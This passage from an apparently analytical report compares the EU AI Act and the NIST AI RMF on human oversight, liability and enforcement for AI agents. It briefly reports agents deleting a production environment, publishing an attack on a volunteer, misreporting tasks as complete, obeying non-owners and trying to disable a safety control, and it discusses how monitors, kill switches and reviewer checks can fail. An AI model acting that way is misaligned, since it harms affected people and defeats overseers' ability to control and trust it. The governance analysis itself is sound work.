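- Map 3.4 covers processes for making sure that operators are proficient with the system.
- Map 3.5 covers the oversight processes themselves, which the organisation should define, assess and document.
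- Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use.

The clothes shop could meet much of this with one page about the agent that maintains its servers. The page might state that the agent installs routine updates without approval, that an employee must approve price changes of more than 5%, and that the engineer on duty may disable the agent's account without consulting a manager. To assess the process, the shop could ask each engineer to stop the agent on a copy of the website and record how long each one takes. This test would also help with Measure 2.6, under which a system should be able to fail safely and safety metrics should reflect response times.

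#### The difference between the frameworks

Both the AI Act and the NIST framework provide for human control. Under NIST's Manage 2.4, somebody should be able to switch off a misbehaving system. The main difference is that the Act sets a minimum for what overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do, while NIST asks the organisation to define and document whatever role it chooses for them.

| | AI Act, for high-risk systems | AI RMF |
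|---|---|---|
| Overriding an output | The system must make this possible, as appropriate and proportionate | Monitoring plans should include appeal and override, but the organisation decides how they work |
| Stopping the system | An overseer must be able to halt it in a safe state | Someone should be able to deactivate it if it departs from its intended use |
| Running without oversight | Not allowed | Acceptable for some systems |
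| Choosing overseers | The deployer must appoint competent people with training, authority and support | The organisation defines the roles and what proficiency they require |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |

The fourth ability in Article 14(4) also applies in "any particular situation", so a recruiter can set the hiring agent aside for an unusual vacancy even though it is working as intended. Manage 2.4 concerns systems that are not working as intended, so it would not by itself give her that power.

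An organisation subject to both the EU AI Act and the NIST framework can write the EU powers into the roles it defines for NIST. It should check whether Govern 3.2, the provision on human roles, has moved from the category on workforce diversity in NIST's draft successor, SI RMF 2.0. gHale reports that the draft keeps the core recommendations of the 2023 version, so the provision may well still be there under another heading.

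### When should the agent wait?

The timing of human involvement greatly affects its cost and value. Four designs are common, and a company can use several of them in one agent.

#### Approval before every action

The easiest design to explain to a customer or a court requires a person to approve each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it. This can prevent harm if the person has time to think, but it does not take an agent out of the high-risk category.

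Unfortunately, it requires a great many people. Suppose a recruitment company's agent takes 4,000 actions a day and a proper review takes two minutes:

```
4,000 actions x 2 minutes          = 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours
133 hours / 8 hours per reviewer   = 17 reviewers, with no breaks
133 hours / 6 hours per reviewer   = 23 reviewers, with time for other work
```

If the company appoints one reviewer for an eight-hour day, she has 7.2 seconds for each of the agent's 4,000 actions. That is enough time to click "approve", but not to read each application, email or calendar entry. If the company hired 23 reviewers, it might have little reason to use the agent.

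Having a person approve every action is more realistic for an agent that takes few actions, each with serious consequences. For example, a manager could easily review ten proposed changes a day to a hospital's staffing plan.

#### Approval above a threshold

A company can let the agent take harmless actions alone and require approval for the rest. The Technology Policy Institute lists a similar approach, human oversight tiered by risk, among the most frequent requests in responses to NIST's call for evidence on agent security.

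If only 4% of the recruitment agent's actions need approval, one reviewer can manage the work, because 160 actions a day at two minutes each take five hours and 20 minutes. The company would probably require approval for actions that affect a particular person, are hard to undo or are unusual for this agent. It should not rely on the agent alone to flag risky actions, because an agent that has misinterpreted a task may also misclassify the risk.

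Thresholds based on a single number are easy to get around, even by accident. If an agent needs approval for purchases over €100, it might buy ten items for €90 each and spend €900 without approval. A daily limit on total spending would prevent this.

A less obvious problem is that a person may review only what the agent selects. The hiring agent might choose ten people from 400 applicants and ask a recruiter to approve the shortlist. She reads those ten applications carefully, but nobody looks at the other 390, even though leaving people out is the most harmful thing the agent does. A rule that requires approval for visible actions doesn't cover these rejections, because the agent never takes a separate action to reject anyone.

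The recruiter could read a random sample of the applications the agent left out. If the agent wrongly excluded 20 of the 390, a sample of 20 would have roughly a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. Reading 20 applications takes 40 minutes at the same pace as before. Sampling won't find every good applicant the agent excluded, but over several vacancies it should reveal whether the agent regularly makes this mistake.

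#### Monitoring with a stop control

The agent can also act freely while a person watches and intervenes if something looks wrong. This requires fewer people, but the agent may take many actions before anyone reacts. At 4,000 actions in an eight-hour day, the recruitment agent takes one every 7.2 seconds. If the overseer needs five minutes to notice a problem, understand it and press stop, the agent will take about 42 more actions in the meantime.

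A short delay makes the stop control more useful. If the system holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, the overseer can still cancel the messages from those five minutes. The system can also keep the previous version of any file it changes. Monitoring with rollback was another frequent request in the filings to NIST, but rollback only helps with reversible actions.

People are also poor at watching for rare events. An overseer who has seen thousands of ordinary calendar entries will struggle to stay alert for the one that matters. Automatic alerts can help, unless they are so frequent that she starts dismissing them.

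#### Limits set in advance

Finally, the company can decide beforehand what the agent may do and enforce those limits through software, so that they hold however fast the agent acts and even when nobody is watching. The clothes shop did this when it removed the agent's access to customers' addresses.

Fixed limits are less useful for matters of judgement. The company can block the hiring agent from opening social media, but it can't write a simple access rule that stops the agent from undervaluing experience abroad. For a high-risk agent, fixed limits also can't replace the overseer's ability to intervene while the system is in use.

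A sensible arrangement for the hiring agent might therefore combine approval of selected actions, monitoring and fixed limits:

| Action | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Open and format applications | Access only to the current vacancy; a log that a recruiter can inspect |
| Score applicants | The recruiter sees the evidence for each score and can change it |
| Produce a shortlist | The recruiter approves it and reads a sample of the applications left out |
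| Invite applicants to interviews | Messages wait ten minutes, and the recruiter can cancel them |
| Send rejections | The agent has no permission to do this; a recruiter sends them |

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

All these arrangements except fixed limits depend on a person noticing that the agent is wrong. Automation bias makes this less likely. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

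This figure is the share of the clinicians' mistakes with AI assistance that the study attributed to their reliance on it. It is not their overall error rate, and it does not mean that they would have done better without AI. The study was small and concerned one kind of diagnosis, so a recruitment company can infer very little about its own reviewers from the exact percentage. But the clinicians were trained professionals with a single scan to judge, and an overseer approving a long series of an agent's actions may well find it harder to stay critical.

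Bauer, who runs a compliance company, argues that a person's ability to correct an AI system declines when the system is good. This is plausible. If an agent makes one mistake in 100 actions, a reviewer who reviews 160 actions a day will see fewer than two mistakes a day on average, so she gets much more practice in agreeing than in objecting. An authority can check that she attended a training course, but her attendance doesn't show whether she would catch the next mistake.

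Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either. Article 14(4) requires the system to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, and a provider might try to comply with a warning on the screen. However, Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that does not change what reviewers do seems unlikely to meet that standard.

Appendix C of the NIST framework calls for more research on how far people are empowered and encouraged to challenge an AI system's output, and suggests that data on how often and why they overrule it may be useful. It also warns that in some tasks an AI system can amplify human biases, so that people and the system together make more biased decisions than either would alone.

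The overrule rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a recruiter accepts every proposal for a month, either the agent was right every time or the recruiter stopped reading. The company can find out which by occasionally adding proposals it knows to be wrong. Two a day would give it 40 after 20 working days. A reviewer who catches 38 of them is providing real protection, but one who catches 15 is not, however many approvals she has logged. The system must discard the false proposals afterwards so that they don't affect real applicants.

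Small details of the interface can also affect the reviewer's decisions. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve. The company could ask for a short explanation in both cases, or let her refuse first and explain later. For some applications, it could hide the agent's score until she has given her own. This takes longer, but it lets the company check whether she can still do the job without the agent.

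### Does Article 14 expect too much?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the powers in Article 14(4) are realistic for agents. They think the provision rests on the naive assumptions that people can follow a system's relevant behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work faster than any person, and several may interact at once. People also have a limited understanding of how an agent reaches its decisions. The agent's provider may not understand this much better, because the underlying model's developer does not have to disclose enough detail for close oversight.

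They also question two common safety tools. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody specified those events in advance, and agents often encounter situations nobody predicted. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes two incidents in which agents caused different kinds of harm. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. In February 2026, an agent using the software OpenClaw wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected the agent's contribution to a software project. Engineers can rebuild a deleted environment, but customers may suffer before they finish. Taking down an article doesn't undo its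 effect on people who have already read it.

Some agent actions are irreversible, but this is not a decisive objection to Article 14. The provision lists the abilities to "disregard, override or reverse" an output as alternatives. If the system holds an email for approval, for example, an overseer can disregard the draft, even though she could not reverse the email once the recipient had read it. A provider can therefore often comply by letting the overseer decide before the irreversible step. The Act also requires these abilities only as appropriate and proportionate, so it does not require every action to be reversible.

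The argument about kill-switches is strongest for automatic ones, because a person with a stop button can react to something nobody predicted if she notices it in time.

Keeping track of what the agent does is a harder problem. An overseer with full legal authority may still face 4,000 log entries, most of which look reasonable. The agent's own summary may not help, because an agent can report a task as complete when it isn't. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticize Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention rather than technical infrastructure, such as anomaly detection and automatic logging. This is a little unfair to the Act as a whole, since Article 12 requires logs and Article 14(4) mentions detecting anomalies. But neither article explains how to turn thousands of records into something a recruiter can understand quickly.

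They want the harmonised standards to explain how providers of autonomous agents can meet the oversight duties. That would be useful, particularly for small firms. Until the standard on human oversight is ready, providers have to decide for themselves how to meet those duties.

Oversight can also be so expensive that it defeats the purpose of using an agent, which is to let it work independently. This is a disadvantage for customers, but it does not show that the law is wrong. If the supervision an agent needs to reject job applicants is unaffordable, the company can give the agent less to do.

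### Oversight before the agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can exercise much of their authority over an agent before it starts. The paper calls this anticipatory oversight, in contrast to reactive oversight, in which a person responds to what the agent is doing or has already done. It accepts that watching an agent's individual actions has limits, but does not conclude from this that Article 14 is unsuitable.

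Their example is an agent that manages correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour and declines meetings when she is busy. Students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled her diary, so after a week the agent has mostly turned away students. The professor considers supervising students one of her most important duties and would never have approved of this pattern. But she could have approved each refusal, because each was reasonable on its own.

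To prevent this, the professor writes down in advance what the agent should pursue, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda. A recruiter could write one for the hiring agent:

```
Purpose         Find applicants who can do the advertised job.

Boundaries      Read only applications for this vacancy.
                Do not search the web for applicants.
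                Do not send rejections.

Considerations  Value relevant experience wherever the applicant gained it.
                Parental leave does not indicate a lack of commitment.

Ask a recruiter when
                - a document is unreadable;
                - an application contains instructions to the agent;
                - repeated scores differ by more than five points; or
                - the agent shortlists people with career breaks less than
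                  half as often as other applicants.
```

The last trigger detects a pattern that no single decision would reveal. It may sometimes go off by chance, especially when there are few applicants, but the recruiter only has to investigate when it does. Software outside the agent should count the results and enforce the boundaries.

The recruiter does not need to predict everything, because after the agent has worked for a while she can inspect its record and revise the agenda where it worked badly. Baum and colleagues describe this as a repeated cycle of specifying, running and inspecting. The professor, for example, learns from the week of refusals that she had not written down the priority she gives to students.

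#### What the system has to support

Baum and colleagues set three conditions for this to work. The system must be able to express the agenda as reasons, not just as a flat list of rules. People must be able to compare what the agent did with the agenda, including across many actions. Changes to the agenda must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect its next round of work.

The rule "Reject anyone who has been out of work for two years" illustrates the first condition, because it leaves out the recruiter's concern. If she explains that the job requires current knowledge of tax law, the agent has grounds to make an exception for an applicant who spent those two years volunteering as a tax adviser.

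Baum and colleagues match these conditions with four of the five abilities in Article 14(4), all except awareness of automation bias. Inspecting the record helps people understand and monitor the agent, and stated reasons help them interpret its output. Being able to change the agenda, along with external controls that stop the agent or hand a task back, helps them override the agent and intervene. Automation bias could easily return during inspection, because a recruiter who has read 20 weekly reports without finding a problem may only glance at the next one.

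The deployer would normally write the agenda, since it knows its own vacancies and policies, and the provider would have to supply an agent that can follow that agenda. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification, which would turn the deployer into the provider. This seems unlikely if the provider planned for such agendas in the initial conformity assessment. The provider can reduce the uncertainty by stating which settings deployers may change and testing the agent across that range.

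#### How far the answer goes

The proposal answers an important part of the objection. People do not have to follow 4,000 actions in real time if they have excluded the worst ones, the system refers doubtful ones to them, and they review the overall pattern soon afterwards. Reactive oversight is still necessary, and Baum and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Somebody has to respond when a trigger goes off, and a high-risk agent needs a way to stop.

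Their argument is philosophical, and they have not tested whether recruiters with a written agenda catch more mistakes than recruiters who approve individual actions. They also focus on one person supervising one or more agents, and they say their account needs more work before it covers institutions as supervisors. Most deployers of high-risk agents are institutions. In a recruitment company, a lawyer may write the boundaries, a manager the purpose and a recruiter the considerations, and the three may disagree about what the agent should do.

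A company could also produce an impressive agenda and never compare it with what the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this risk an illusion of control, and believe their conditions make it easier to detect but do not prevent it. An authority could ask for the last three changes to the agenda and the cases that prompted them. If nobody has changed the agenda after the agent has handled 50,000 applications, the first draft may have been unusually good, or nobody may have been inspecting the results.

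Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They cite a live test in which Shapira and colleagues catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents obeying people who were not their owners, disclosing sensitive information and taking destructive actions on a computer system. Baum and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until it can meet the conditions. They do not claim that deploying it sooner would necessarily violate Article 14, because the oversight the law requires depends on the agent's risks, autonomy and context.

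Instead of waiting, a provider can reduce the agent's autonomy to a level its overseers can handle. The hiring agent could collect applications, check that they are complete and book interviews, while recruiters read the applications and choose the shortlist. The provider could then let the agent suggest scores for one type of vacancy, insert some wrong scores, and count how many the recruiters catch before giving the agent more to do.

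## Deciding who answers for the agent

Even when someone has the power to stop an agent, it can be unclear who answers for what it has already done. Suppose the hiring agent misreads employment dates for three months, and 40 qualified applicants never get an interview. The developer of the model, the firm that built the agent, the recruitment company that used it and the recruiter who released the shortlists all played some part. The law firm Steptoe points out that dividing responsibility among so many parties may be difficult, because traditional liability rules depend on clearly defined roles.

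Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem and argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between companies in the chain. The AI Act addresses the problem by assigning duties to legal roles, and public authorities enforce those duties. The NIST framework has each organisation assign responsibility to its own people, and nobody outside checks the result unless a contract or law provides for it.

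| Party | Role under the AI Act | What the Act expects | What the NIST framework recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documentation; further duties if the model has systemic risk | Named people responsible for the model's risks |
| Agent builder | Provider of a high-risk system | Design, assessment, monitoring and incident reports | Named people responsible for the agent's risks; a plan in case the model fails |
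| Recruitment company | Deployer | Proper use, oversight, logs and information for people affected | Named people who may approve or restrict the agent; checks on its supplier |
| Applicant | Affected person | No duties; a right to complain and to get an explanation | No rights, though organisations should seek feedback |

### When a customer becomes the provider

A company can acquire the provider's duties without writing any software. Under Article 25(1), in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, this happens to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does any of the following:

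- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the recruitment company renamed the agent "TalentMatch" and offered it to clients, it would become the provider even if it changed nothing else. The Act allows a contract to allocate the duties differently after a rebranding, so the company and the builder should agree beforehand who keeps the documentation and who reports incidents. The Act has no such provision for a company that connects the agent to a new tool for searching applicants' social media, or uses a general office agent to rank them.

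The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. The recruitment company has to document, assess and monitor software it did not write, with whatever help the original provider is required to give. Before connecting a new tool, the company would be wise to ask the provider whether the initial assessment covered the change, and to get the answer in writing.

A manufacturer can become the provider without modifying the AI system. This happens when a high-risk system is a safety component of a lift, a toy or another product covered by Section A of Annex I, and goes on the market with that product under the manufacturer's name.

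### What suppliers owe the provider

The builder of the hiring agent depends on a model, a service that reads CVs and perhaps a calendar tool. The written agreements required by Article 25(4) must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the builder needs to comply with the Act. The agreement with the CV service might cover how often the service misreads dates, advance notice of any new version, and access to records after a failure.

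Suppliers that publicly release tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not need such an agreement, but this exception does not cover general-purpose AI models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, which could help a small builder that has little bargaining power against a large model developer.

Since the 2026 amendment, authorities can fine "providers and operators" for breaching Article 25(4). The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, importer, distributor or authorised representative. A company that only supplies an ordinary calendar tool may be none of these. The builder could therefore face a fine for a missing agreement even if the supplier refused to sign it.

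### The deployer's duties

Human oversight is only part of what Article 26 requires of the recruitment company. It must also:

- use the agent according to the instructions;
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the provider or distributor and the authority if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed;
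- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses the agent in its own workplace;
- tell people when the agent makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Job applicants are not yet workers, so they depend on the general duty to inform people about decisions. A sentence in the job advertisement could meet that duty. Without that notice, an applicant would have little reason to ask how an agent had scored her.

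Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. If applicants in some country have a year to bring a discrimination claim, a company that deletes its logs after seven months may be unable to defend itself. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so the company can keep them longer if data protection law allows it. If the builder stores the logs on its own servers, the company should secure access by contract.

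Public authorities must register their use of Annex III systems. If an authority finds that the system it plans to use is not in the EU database, it must not use that system.

### Assessing the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess an agent's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover critical infrastructure. A town council therefore has to assess a hiring agent, while a private company that provides no public services can use the same agent without an assessment.

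If the council wanted an agent to recommend decisions on housing benefit, its assessment would have to describe:

- how it handles applications, and what the agent does in that process;
- for how long and how often it will use the agent;
- which groups the agent is likely to affect, such as tenants with irregular incomes;
- what harm they could suffer, such as losing a home after a wrong refusal;
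- how officers will oversee the agent;
- what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how tenants can complain.

The council must send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office has to develop. The council may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider. The 2026 amendment also lets it copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but a data protection assessment may cover the storage of payslips in detail without covering eviction.

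The council must update the assessment when part of it becomes outdated, for example because the agent gains permission to suspend payments. The council does not need the authority's approval before it starts using the agent, so the assessment's value depends heavily on whether the council is willing to change its plans.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority in the member state where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, suspicion is enough. The final deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

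| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules itself.

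An agent's discrimination may emerge slowly, which makes it harder to date than a sudden event such as an explosion. Suppose the builder's weekly tests show that applicants over 50 have begun to score five points lower than younger applicants with the same experience. The builder might reasonably want a second test before calling this a breach of anti-discrimination law. The Act allows an incomplete initial report, so the builder can alert the authority first and add the analysis later.

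The provider also has to investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An obvious repair to an agent, such as clearing its memory and replacing the model, could destroy the evidence of why the scores had changed. The builder should first suspend the agent and save a copy of its memory, logs, tools and model version.

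Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and only after harm has occurred. If the clothes shop's agent deleted every order, its provider would not have to report it under this article. A high-risk agent's failed attempt to disable a safety control would not be a serious incident either, although it would count as a near-miss under the American agencies' October practices.

### The right to an explanation

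Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision it made based on output from a high-risk Annex III system. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The rule again excludes critical infrastructure systems. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

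A useful reply to the rejected applicant might be, "The agent gave your experience 31 points out of 100 because it recorded that your last job ended in 2020. No recruiter checked this score, and everyone on the shortlist had at least 60." She could then show that the date was wrong, which she could not do if the reply were only "We considered a range of factors."

The company might argue that a recruiter made the decision herself and did not base it on the agent's output. That would be hard to defend for the 390 applications she never opened. But Article 86 gives an applicant only the right to an explanation. It does not require the company to reconsider the application, even if the explanation reveals an obvious mistake.

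### Fines

Article 99 sets maximum fines for three groups of infringements. The percentages refer to a company's total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
| Listed duties, including those of providers (Article 16), deployers (Article 26) and suppliers (Article 25(4)), and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
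| Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

The limit is the higher of the two figures for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for breaching its duties as a provider, while the limit for a small firm with a turnover of €4 million would be €120,000. Small mid-caps, which are slightly larger than medium-sized companies, also get the lower limit, except for prohibited practices.

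Authorities must consider the circumstances, including how many people suffered harm, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and whether it reported its own infringement. The Commission can separately fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

The list in Article 99(4) omits the rights assessment in Article 27, incident reporting in Article 73 and the explanation in Article 86. A provider with no procedure for reporting incidents would still breach its quality management duties, which the list does cover. Member states must also set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the consequences of refusing an explanation may vary by country. Each state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so the rights assessment, which falls largely on public bodies, may carry the weakest penalty.

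The gap is smaller for companies that the AI Office supervises, because Article 75c allows the Office to fine them for infringing any applicable provision, including those missing from the list.

### Compensation for victims

If an authority fines the builder of the hiring agent €100,000, the 40 applicants receive none of it. The AI Act's section on remedies gives people the right to complain to an authority and the right to an explanation, but no claim for damages. Consumer organisations can also enforce the Act through collective actions. These actions may help to stop an unlawful practice, but they do not create a right to compensation where other law provides none.

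The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims involving AI easier to prove, but Bauer notes that it withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and plans no replacement. At EU level, that leaves the new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date.

The Directive explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not negligent, but the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Bauer explains that the new rules make this easier by adding duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that the company can rebut. One presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A court can also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules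 meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so a provider's failure to comply with the AI Act could support a claim.

Suppose an agent switches off a boiler's ventilation and a family suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. The family could use the disclosure rules to obtain the agent's logs, and would not have to show exactly which step in the model's reasoning went wrong.

The rejected applicants would gain almost nothing from the Directive. It covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves. The people most affected by Annex III systems for hiring, credit and benefits therefore have to rely on other law, mainly national anti-discrimination law and the GDPR's right to compensation. The Directive also protects only individuals, so the clothes shop could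 not use it to claim for its deleted orders.

### Responsibility inside the organisation

Under Govern 2 of the NIST framework, each organisation should document roles and lines of communication for AI risks, train its staff and partners, and have its executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about those risks. The framework does not specify whether the builder or the recruitment company should answer to an applicant.

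At the clothes shop, this could mean the engineer on duty may disable the agent, the head of operations decides which permissions it has, and a director answers for any risk the shop has rated high. If the agent deletes the orders, the director cannot simply blame the engineer for access the director approved. Making the whole technology team responsible would be much less useful, because nobody on the team would know whose job it was to object.

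The AI Act leaves more of this open, but Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assign responsibilities within its quality management system. Developers of models with systemic risk can also follow a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code divides responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These might fall to the board, the head of research, a risk officer and an internal auditor. Developers that follow the code must give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

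A company's internal documents do not change its legal role, so the recruitment company is the deployer even if they name the software supplier as "responsible for AI". An organisation that uses both frameworks can list its duties under the AI Act and assign a person to each. The person assigned to incident reporting should be able to act within two days.

#### Third parties

Govern 6 deals with risks from other companies' software, data and AI systems, including intellectual property infringement. It also calls for plans in case a high-risk third-party system fails. The clothes shop might plan for a script to install security updates and its developers to handle everything else if its model supplier has an outage.

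Govern 6 of the NIST framework makes the shop responsible for choosing and supervising its suppliers but gives it no power over them. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires an agreement, whereas a supplier can decline any request the shop makes under Govern 6. If a supplier declines, the shop has to accept the risk, limit what the agent may do or find another supplier.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

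NIST cannot investigate or fine an organisation that ignores its framework. The framework can still have legal consequences if a contract, a tender or a state law refers to it.

#### Contracts and procurement

A hospital could make its supplier promise to manage an agent's risks according to the framework, and terminate the contract or claim damages if the supplier did not. A public body could include the same promise in a tender. "Aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is a weak promise, however, because the framework sets no thresholds and lets organisations choose which outcomes to pursue. It is better to specify the supplier's duties, such as naming an executive who accepts the remaining risk, reporting failures within 48 hours and providing its test results.

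A promise to pay is also worth only as much as the customer can collect. Bauer models this for companies that promise effective human oversight. If a failure costs the customer €100,000 and the customer can prove only half of such failures, the promised payment has to be €200,000 to make up for the rest. But a court may refuse to enforce a payment well above the actual loss, and a small supplier may not have the money. Bauer also mentions insurers' exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, which make it less likely that the supplier can pay. The model uses calibrated figures, not measured ones, but the basic advice to check the supplier's finances and insurance as well as the wording of the contract is sound.

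#### Texas

Texas has the clearest current example of a state law that refers to NIST. Under provisions of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) that took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant is not liable for a violation that it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile. Substantial compliance with another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk framework also qualifies, and the AI RMF itself should count as one.

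This could save a company a lot of money, because penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

The defence has limited use because the law mostly prohibits intentional acts. For example, it forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. If the hiring agent accidentally undervalued older applicants, the company would probably not need the NIST defence under this law. It might still need to defend itself under ordinary employment law, where the Texas provision offers no such protection.

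#### Colorado

Colorado used to be the other main example. Its 2024 AI Act required deployers to use reasonable care, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could demonstrate this with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which does not mention NIST.

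The replacement also drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the required risk management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The law firm sees this as a simplification that removes vague standards. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), regards the lost requirements as important safety measures. A company can no longer rely on the NIST framework for a statutory defence in Colorado.

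Colorado's new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and focuses on the people affected. If an automated system materially influences a decision to reject a job applicant, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. The applicant can also ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed, so a sales page can matter much as it does under the AI Act.

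The law also voids any contract clause that makes one of the companies cover liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. It still allows insurance, and it makes an exception for developers whose customers use the system in ways the developer never intended.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law's start. The attorney general's draft rules of October keep the January date. A promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" appears only in the cover letter, not in the rules themselves, so companies should not plan on leniency. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that such a promise does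 not bind future enforcement and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules.

### Can the EU enforce its rules?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that European authorities can enforce the AI Act effectively against agents. Providers have wide discretion, and industry helps write the standards they follow. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which may delay action while they work out who is responsible. Supervising agents also requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide.

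The 2026 amendment addresses some of this by letting the AI Office inspect the companies it supervises, appoint outside experts and recover its costs from those that break the rules. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. Member states must give their authorities enough money and qualified staff.

But a legal duty to employ experts does not ensure that they can be found, and responsibility remains divided. If a model developer sells its own hiring agent, the AI Office supervises the developer while a national authority supervises the recruitment company. If the national authority suspects the developer of an infringement, it can ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In that time, the agent could process about 48,000 applications at a rate of 400 a day.

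Self-assessment makes the shortage of staff more serious. Suppose compliance would cost the small firm €50,000 and its maximum fine is €120,000. If the chance of an inspection is 1%, the expected fine is at most €1,200. A dishonest firm might take that risk, although it could also lose customers or have to withdraw its product.

The best defence of self-assessment is that requiring official approval for every agent before release would take even more experts. An understaffed authority would either delay harmless products or approve agents without examining them properly. Self-assessment lets authorities concentrate on suspicious cases, which they can find through complaints and reports from employees, whom EU whistleblower rules protect. They can then demand test data, and even source code if other checks prove insufficient.

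The critics are probably right that regulators lack resources, but that is a stronger argument for hiring inspectors and making unannounced checks than for abandoning self-assessment. Nobody can yet judge the results for Annex III systems, because those duties do not begin until December 2027. Enforcement resources are also limited outside Europe. Colorado has budgeted $46,190 to enforce its new law in 2026–27, which assumes less than half of one full-time post.

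### Does voluntary accountability survive when it is expensive?

The main criticism of NIST's approach is that an organisation can ignore its own rules when they become inconvenient. Suppose it would cost the clothes shop €30,000 a year to keep its agent away from customers' addresses. Without that restriction, leaks would cause an average of €100,000 of harm a year, of which the shop would bear only €10,000. The restriction would therefore leave society €70,000 a year better off but the shop €20,000 worse off. Naming a responsible director does not change those figures, and the director's bonus may depend on profits.

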